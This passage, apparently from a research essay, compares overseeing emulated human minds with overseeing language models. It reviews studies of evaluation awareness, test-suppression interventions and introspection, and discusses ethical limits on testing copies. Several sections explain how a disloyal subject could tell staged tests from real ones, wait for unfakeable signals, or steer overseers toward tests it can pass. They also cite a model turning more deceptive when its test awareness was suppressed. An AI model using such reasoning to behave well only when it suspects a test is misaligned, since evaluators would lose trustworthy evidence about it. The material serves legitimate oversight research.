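If f is 10 percent, the project runs about nine times faster than a human team, and if f is 1 percent, it runs 50 times faster. Shulman argued that the gains could be large even with supervision.

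Whether he is right depends on how much easier the work is to check than to do. Decoders are a promising case because an untrusted emulation might spend years of subjective time designing one that people could test in an afternoon, using recordings the emulation had never seen. It would be harder to rule out that the emulation had deliberately designed the decoder to pass every test but miss the emulation's own plans.

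Low-fidelity emulations would be convenient subjects for experiments, but the results might not apply to later, more faithful emulations. For example, a circuit whose activity predicts betrayal in a damaged and much-altered brain may have a different function in a faithful one.

### Language models that recognise a test

A staged temptation is informative only if the subject believes it is real. Language models provide the best evidence on how often subjects recognize tests, because researchers have measured both what models write about being tested and what their activations indicate.

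Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six openly available models. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was told it was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. The average difference in activations gave a direction for "this is a test". At the best layer, this direction separated real users' messages from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7 in every model.

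Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 responses from each model to the honesty questions and had another AI model score them for signs that the model was aware of being tested. At least 93.9 percent of each model's responses showed none. The scores correlated only weakly with the probe's readings, below 0.19 at every layer, so responses were hardly more likely to mention a test when the probe's readings indicated one.

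An AUC of 0.7 is modest, and benchmark questions differ from real messages in style as well as purpose, so the probe may partly detect that style. Still, when the researchers pushed activations towards the "test" side, the models mentioned being tested more often, so the direction has some effect on what they write.

In other experiments, models suspected far more often that they were being tested. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, gave harmful requests to the reasoning model QwQ-32B and to versions of another model, OLMo 3, from three stages of its training. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the models identified the request as a test in their written reasoning in 12.6 to 51.8 percent of runs. OLMo 3 did so much more often after reinforcement learning, the last of the three stages,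 than after the earlier two.

The statistical limit is weaker if the subject recognises some of the tests. Suppose a subject always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 51.8 percent of 3,000 tests. Only about 1,450 runs then provide evidence about real use, and the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 480. If it recognises 90 percent, the limit is 1 in 100. These figures assume that the overseers know how often the subject recognises a test, and Heidari's results suggest that they could not learn this from what it writes. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model's output referred to being tested so frequently that the results were unreliable.

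Feng's group tried to remove the model's suspicion that it was being tested. They compared each unit's activity in sentences where the model said it was being tested with its activity in the rest of the same reasoning. They then held each of the 5,000 units that differed most at its usual level in the other sentences. The share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell to at most 1.4 percent, while holding randomly chosen units the same way had little effect. A separate probe for unspoken awareness of being tested also gave lower readings, even before the model had started to reason, and the model did as well as before on tests of general ability.

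QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests. The loss of its written remarks about being tested accounted for only 4 to 10 percent of this drop, and refusals fell even in runs where it had never mentioned a test. This is evidence against the explanation that the model had been refusing because it thought someone was testing it. Feng and colleagues found that many of the same units also push the model directly towards refusing. When they held the units fixed but preserved this direct effect, about half of the lost refusals came back, while the remarks about testing stayed rare.

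This complicates earlier findings. Anthropic, for example, found that Claude Opus 4.7 became more deceptive when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. The model may behave worse when it believes nobody is testing it, or the intervention may have damaged whatever makes it honest. Kissane's group avoided this ambiguity by making the tests more realistic instead of altering the model, and found no significant change in the rate of cheating.

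An emulation's overseers would face the same choice. To learn what suspicion looks like in the engineer's brain, they could truthfully tell some copies that they were being tested and compare them with copies they hadn't told. They could then suppress the pattern during tests, but it might also be part of her general caution, in which case the engineer they tested would differ from the one they employed. It would be safer to leave the pattern alone and set aside the runs in which it appeared. Even that could mislead them, because the engineer has more reason to look out for traps when she is disloyal, so the discarded runs might be the ones they most needed to see.

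### Testing someone who knows that she is an emulation

The engineer might be easier to test if she didn't know that she was an emulation, since she would not suspect that anyone could rewind her. But her employer would have to simulate an ordinary life around her, including everyone she talks to. The most important tests would also make no sense to her. For example, an offer to copy her to a computer beyond her employer's reach would not tempt her, because she would believe she had a biological body.

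If she does know, she has good reason to suspect a test even when the staging is perfect. Suppose her employer stages the offer 3,000 times and a real one arrives once. Each time, she sees the same thing and remembers no earlier offers. She should put the odds that the offer is a test at 3,000 to 1, so even a disloyal engineer would refuse it. A language model could reason the same way if it knew how often developers test models.

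Her suspicion would make the results less informative, but it might make her behave better in real life, because she could not rule out a test there either. Bradley and Saad mention that a company might deliberately use this as a safeguard after deployment. The safeguard fails if she finds a sign that a situation is real and the company cannot fake that sign. For example, she might wait for an offer that depended on long conversations with dozens of strangers, assuming that nobody would pay to stage it 3,000 times.

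An engineer's knowledge of her situation would help in one respect, because she could agree to be tested, report honestly when she suspected a test, and suggest temptations that would work on her. Overseers could learn a lot this way from a loyal engineer, but a disloyal one could use the same cooperation to steer them towards temptations she knows she can resist.

### Which experiments the ethical objections would rule out

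An emulated person may be able to suffer, and nobody knows how to settle the question. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. According to BioEdge, he wants researchers to assume that an emulation may have any mental property the original has, and to treat it accordingly. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) summarises a talk in which he suggested that an experiment too painful for a real animal may also be too painful for its emulation. By the same reasoning, an ethics committee should forbid any experiment on an emulated person that it would forbid on a living one.

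Someone who doubts that software can be conscious might not accept this. Bradley and Saad reply that the testing would involve so many copies that it would need a justification even if there were only a 1 percent chance that an emulation matters as much as a person.

They list ten ways Emma's makers wrong her, from creating her for their own purposes to denying her a vote. Some, such as brainwashing, involve changing her values, which overseers could avoid by only inspecting her. The table lists the objections most relevant to inspection and what each would rule out if overseers fully accepted it.

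| Objection | Experiments it would rule out | Experiments that might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Staged offers that the copy takes for real | Tests that overseers announce |
| Suffering | Tests of loyalty under fear, grief or isolation | Tests in ordinary working situations |
| Deletion | Any run that ends with the erasure of the copy | Recordings of one continuous life, or runs whose copies the operators keep |
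| Mental privacy | Constant decoding of her thoughts | Narrow checks at agreed times |
| Lack of consent | Anything she has not agreed to | Experiments she agreed to and can still stop |

Deception matters most for the statistics, because a temptation reveals little if the engineer knows it is a test. She could agree in advance to surprise tests, much as patients agree to a trial in which they may receive a placebo. Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma could give informed consent, since her makers deceive her about nearly everything, including her relationships and where she is. The engineer is deceived less if she knows that she is an emulation and that some offers are false. Even a plain replay would deceive the copy slightly, because she would think it was still Tuesday.

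Emma's makers put her through bereavement, betrayal and social exclusion to see whether her loyalty survives. They could monitor her brain for signs of pain and stop in time, but Bradley and Saad point out that much of her training puts her in states unlike those of any human brain, where such signs may mean nothing. A faithful copy of an adult would be easier to monitor. A company might also try to make up for the suffering with pleasant experiences, but Bradley and Saad answer that compensation doesn't erase a wrong, and that a benefit to one person can't make up for harm to another. The second objection is especially relevant to copies. If the company erases the copy that went through the bereavement test, compensating the copy that keeps working as an engineer does nothing for the erased one.

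It is less clear whether erasing a copy harms it. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad partly because it irreversibly ends someone's experience and identity, and that emulations could have "partial deaths" that seem less bad, such as losing only the memories since the last backup. An emulated engineer who loses an hour of memories has arguably suffered something like a blackout. A copy that runs for a year while the original carries on elsewhere would lose more if erased. *Can software suffer?*, a Cision press release about Sandberg's paper, lists the status of such parallel copies among the questions it raises.

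Operators could pause copies instead of erasing them, but at 2 petabytes for each full set of synapses, 3,000 copies would take up 6 exabytes. Recomputing a copy from the shared saved state when needed would take less storage, but the copy would then have to live through the test again. Bradley and Saad ask what would stop a company from eventually deleting its backups, and they count the extra copies as further cases of wrongful creation.

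Constant mind-reading would be an extreme form of surveillance. Bradley and Saad compare it to life under a futuristic totalitarian state, and note that the monitoring works best when Emma doesn't know about it. In her talk, Salamon illustrated her plan for testing emulated people with a picture of the Panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know when a guard is watching, and called it "sort of a dystopic vision". An employer could limit the intrusion by having a program decode only whether the engineer was planning to copy the access key, and discard the rest of the recording, but an overseer who doesn't know what to look for would want to keep the whole recording.

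Consent could answer several of these objections. Emma's makers cannot ask her until they have built her, and the way they build her shapes what she will agree to. But a company that scans a volunteer can ask the volunteer first. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that copies could even agree to the terms of their lives before anyone creates them, including the conditions under which those lives end. However, the volunteer who signs is not the copy that faces deletion, and the copy may change its mind. It can use a right to withdraw only if it knows it is in an experiment, and knowing that would ruin a covert test.

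Bradley and Saad also consider the defence that testing emulations is a lesser evil than releasing untested ones. They don't rule it out but are wary of it, because people have excused many atrocities by appealing to the good of their own group. They add that if every company mistreats its emulations for fear that a less scrupulous rival will win, that fear creates the race the companies use as an excuse.

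Chomanski argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) that the vulnerability of emulated minds is more a problem of institutional design than of individual ethics. An outside body could hold the keys to the saved states, so that the engineer's employer could not start a copy of her without permission. It could also approve covert tests one at a time, cap the number of runs, and refuse tests that depended on grief or fear. With a cap of 300 runs, the tests could not rule out a betrayal rate below 1 in 100, even if she refused every offer and never suspected a test.

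## Whether familiarity with human minds makes brains easier to read

If ethical limits kept the number of experiments on copies small, overseers would have to rely more on what they already know about people. An emulated engineer would have a human brain and human feelings and would speak ordinary English, and her overseers would have dealt with human minds all their lives. This would probably help them interpret her brain, although some of what people believe about minds, including their own, is wrong.

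### What overseers would know in advance

To label brain activity, researchers need a list of things it might represent, and everyday language provides one for human brains. Nearly everyone feels fear, recognises faces and rehearses conversations, so overseers can assume that the engineer does too and look for the activity that goes with each.

Overseers can use what is known about human anatomy to narrow their search. The areas for vision, speech and movement lie in roughly the same places in most people, and doctors have studied the effects of brain injuries for more than a century. In 1953, for example, a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from a man known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. could hardly form new memories of events, so overseers studying how the engineer remembers a conversation could start with those areas. Drugs provide similar evidence about the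 brain's chemicals, because patients can describe how a drug changes their mood.

Even crude tools can locate some brain functions. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would keep pressing a lever to send current into certain parts of their brains, and Robert Heath later reported similar effects in people. They did this without a wiring map or modern statistics, which suggests that brains might be easier to interpret than trained networks. But an overseer who knows which areas produce reward still doesn't know what a particular person finds rewarding. Researchers have since found comparable controls in language models, too, such as a single direction in the activations that makes many chatbots refuse requests.

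The engineer could also describe her own thoughts, and her overseers would have a lifetime's practice judging whether people mean what they say. A colleague might notice, without looking at her brain, that she had become evasive.

Overseers could find the engineer's personality familiar without understanding how her brain works or knowing which of her neurons mattered. As Robin Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, people could build an emulation by learning how each type of cell processes signals, without knowing why that works at higher levels of organisation.

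### Whether sparse wiring gives neurons clearer meanings

Brains may also be easier to read because each neuron receives input from only a small fraction of the others. Suppose a neuron has to respond when the eyes are looking at a tree, and earlier neurons represent trees with a pattern spread over 500 cells. A unit in an artificial network could add up the whole pattern, because it usually receives every number from the layer before, but a neuron connected to only a few of the 500 cells could not. Learning in a brain should therefore favour patterns concentrated in a few cells, which an overseer could label more easily. The need to save energy should have the same effect, because every spike uses some.

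Another part of the argument is that dropout, a training technique in which engineers switch off randomly chosen units at each step, encourages networks to spread concepts across several units. If they switch off 10 percent of units, a concept stored in one unit disappears a tenth of the time, but a concept stored in three disappears completely only one time in a thousand. But living synapses often fail to pass on a spike, so brains may need to store concepts redundantly too.

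The number of connections also weakens the argument. A neuron has about 2,000 inputs, which is enough to combine a pattern spread over hundreds of cells, as long as those cells connect to it. This is true even though the neuron receives input from only one in 43 million of the brain's other neurons. A unit that reads the main activations of Llama 3.1 405B has 16,384 inputs, only about eight times as many.

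Some neurons respond to several different things, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) lists this as a problem that brains share with artificial networks. In the recordings from the paralysed man's parietal cortex, 27 percent of the cells that responded to location encoded both the goal of a reach and its path. This is a mild case, because a goal and a path are closely related.

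Some neurons also appear to have clear meanings. Researchers have found cells in the temporal lobe that respond to many photographs of one celebrity, and even to the celebrity's written name. But nobody can show a patient enough pictures to rule out that such a cell also responds to something else. An emulation's operators could find out by showing a million pictures to copies of it.

Sparse wiring may make a brain easier to read than a densely wired network of the same size. But an emulated human brain would be far larger than the leading AI models of 2025, so overseers would be choosing between systems of very different sizes.

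### Using one emulation to read another

In *The Age of Em*, a book about a future economy of emulated human workers, Hanson (2016) suggests that one emulation could read the surface of another's mind if someone put matching areas of their brains into matching states.

Suppose overseers want to know what the engineer is picturing. Operators could record the activity in her visual areas, find the corresponding neurons in a second emulation, the reader, and make them fire the same way. If this worked, the reader would picture the same server room and could describe it. Nobody would have to label the engineer's neural activity, because the reader's brain would interpret it.

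If the reader is a fresh copy of the engineer, each of its neurons has an exact counterpart in the engineer's brain, which is not true of two different people. *AR might be the key to BCI and eventually emulation*, a forum post, suggests that a one-to-one correspondence between people's brain codes is unlikely. Functional alignment provides only an approximate translation between them.

Even a perfect translation of one brain area might not be enough, because the rest of the reader's brain would also have to respond as the engineer's does, and the same pattern might have different associations for the two people. The method would also miss any plan that the engineer was not thinking about at the time.

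A recent copy of the engineer would read her brain most accurately, but it would share any disloyal plan she had and could lie about what it saw. A loyal stranger would have less reason to lie but might get a garbled version of her thoughts. Overseers could avoid both problems by using a copy made before she formed the plan, if they knew when that was.

Researchers already do something similar when they have a copy of a language model describe the original's activations in words. The copy starts with the same weights, so it encodes information the same way the original does.

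### What people get wrong about themselves

Even an honest engineer might give wrong answers about herself. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the rightmost pair, but when the researchers asked why, none mentioned its position. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI research, cites this work as evidence that people can confidently explain their choices with reasons that did not cause them.

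In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Most people did not notice the swap and explained a choice they had not made, a phenomenon known as choice blindness. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

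These experiments concern the causes of choices. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more about their own attention, feelings and plans than observers do. An honest engineer's answer to "Are you planning to copy the access key?" would therefore be more reliable than her answer to "Why did you stay late on Tuesday?"

Operators could check an emulated person's explanation of a choice by rerunning the choice with copies of her. If she says she chose a server because it was the fastest, they could make a different server the fastest for some copies and change only the order of the server list for others. If only the order affected the choice, her explanation was wrong.

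The words in her answers might not match how her brain is organised. H.M. got better from day to day at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember practising. The everyday word "memory" therefore covers at least two abilities that depend on different parts of the brain. "Loyalty" might also cover several things, such as affection for colleagues, habit and fear of getting caught. If overseers trained one detector for all of these, it might classify the engineer as loyal when she was only afraid, and she might betray them as soon as she felt safe.

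### Trust in a familiar person

A familiar face and voice could make overseers too trusting. People are only slightly better than chance at spotting strangers' lies, and knowing someone well may make them more confident without making them much more accurate. If errors in the emulation had changed the engineer's scruples but not her jokes and mannerisms, her old friends might be slower than other people to suspect it.

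Familiarity also becomes less useful as operators alter an emulation, because nobody has experience judging a person with even a few such alterations. Hanson expects brains to remain poorly understood, which would limit the useful changes operators can make, but he still imagines a time when 1,000 are available.

He also expects emulations to work at about a thousand times human speed. An emulated engineer running at that speed would live through almost two years while her human supervisor was away for 16 hours overnight. At five times human speed, the highest that djbinder considers feasible, she would live through a little over three days, and the supervisor would still know her fairly well. An emulated supervisor could run as fast as the engineer, but someone would then have to check the supervisor.

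### How well language models describe their own states

Language models are familiar in some ways too. They learn from text that people wrote, many of their features correspond to everyday concepts such as spiders or Texas, and they can answer questions about themselves. But they may use unfamiliar methods. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one part of the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another computes the last digit. When researchers asked the model how it did the sum, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

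Artificial neural networks also make some unfamiliar mistakes. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* describes an image classifier that recognised a photograph of a chihuahua but confidently called it a microwave after someone added noise too faint for people to see. Similar attacks work on language models.

To test whether a model can report its own internal states, researchers need to know what the right answer is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes a way to do this, which first appeared in Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). He recorded a model's activations for a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average for other words to get a direction v for that concept. He then replaced the activations h in one layer with

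h + αv

where α sets the strength of the injection. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly.

Other researchers repeated the test on openly available models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B. The researchers suspected that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts, so they also tested it after removing the direction that makes it refuse requests.

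| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed it and named the concept | Reported one when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, at the best settings | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 trials |
| Qwen3-235B, at the best layer for each measure | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B, at the best layer | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

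The models detected injections much more often than they correctly named the injected concept. Qwen's wrong answers were "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then make up what it is, and compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. Some of the detections may also be false. At one setting that worked well in the main test, injections made Qwen answer 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

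Lindsey ran another test that resembles choice blindness. He inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. But if he had also injected the direction for "bread" into its earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as its own. This is some evidence of introspection, because the model's answer depended on its internal state. But anyone who can change that state can also make the answer false.

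The results depend heavily on how researchers ask. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied injections even when its middle layers contained clear signs of them. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9 percent of injections, up from 0.3 percent, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. An overseer who believed the original denials would have missed nearly all the injections.

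Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that these experiments show introspection. They added trials in which the prompt described the model as obsessed with a concept but its activations were left unchanged. Two models that had passed the original test often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when the models could answer that the prompt had been manipulated, they could not reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. The models may only have been detecting that something was unusual. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) supports a causal link between injected disturbances and models' reports, but a simple detector of unusual activity would also produce such a link.

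Some of models' apparent self-knowledge is no more accurate than an outside observer's guess. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a test in which models estimated their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. They reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, largely regardless of the real setting. Another model that saw the same text guessed just as well. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The survey calls the evidence on privileged self-knowledge mixed.

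For an overseer with full read access, the more practical question is whether asking a model reveals anything that reading its activations doesn't. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* by disturbing a model's activations on one of nine sentences and asking which sentence it was. OLMo 3 32B answered correctly 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 99.1 percent for a probe trained on 288 labelled examples. When they disturbed the activations six layers later, OLMo's accuracy fell to 37.7 percent.

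Even in a network with random, untrained weights, a probe could find the disturbed sentence 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing. Such a disturbance therefore leaves an obvious trace, and a model that reports it may be unable to report a subtler plan. Asking the model needs no labelled examples, though, so its answers could still suggest what to look for.

### Methods that both fields use

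Many interpretability methods have counterparts in neuroscience. Probes resemble brain decoders, and removing a unit from a network resembles studying a brain injury. He et al. recommend that interpretability researchers also adopt a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. A cash register, for example, solves the problem of addition. Its procedure might be to add decimal digits and carry, and its parts might be cogs or chips.

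For deception, the first level would include what counts as deceiving someone and when a model does it. The second would include how the model represents the truth and its intention to hide it, and the third would include which units are involved. He and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most interpretability work had concentrated on the third level and that the first remained relatively unexplored. The lie detectors that turned out to detect disobedience are an example of what can go wrong when the first level is neglected.

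Methods have also moved in the other direction, and some of the best brain decoders now contain trained networks that nobody fully understands.

The Transmitter points out that neuroscientists had a head start of many decades in studying tangled networks. Their experience does not show whether brains are easier or harder to read than artificial networks. Methods moved between the two fields because both have to interpret patterns spread over many units, and the slow progress of neuroscience may reflect its far worse recordings. A fair comparison would apply the same method to an emulation and a language model, with full access to both.

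Lindsey's injection test would be a good candidate. If the engineer had agreed, operators could add a pattern for "bread" to the activity of a copy of her and ask whether the copy noticed anything unusual. Nobody has run such a test on a person with this precision, so there is no human rate to compare with Opus 4.1's 20 percent. The copy might do much better, or it might not notice the change and attribute its thoughts of bread to hunger.
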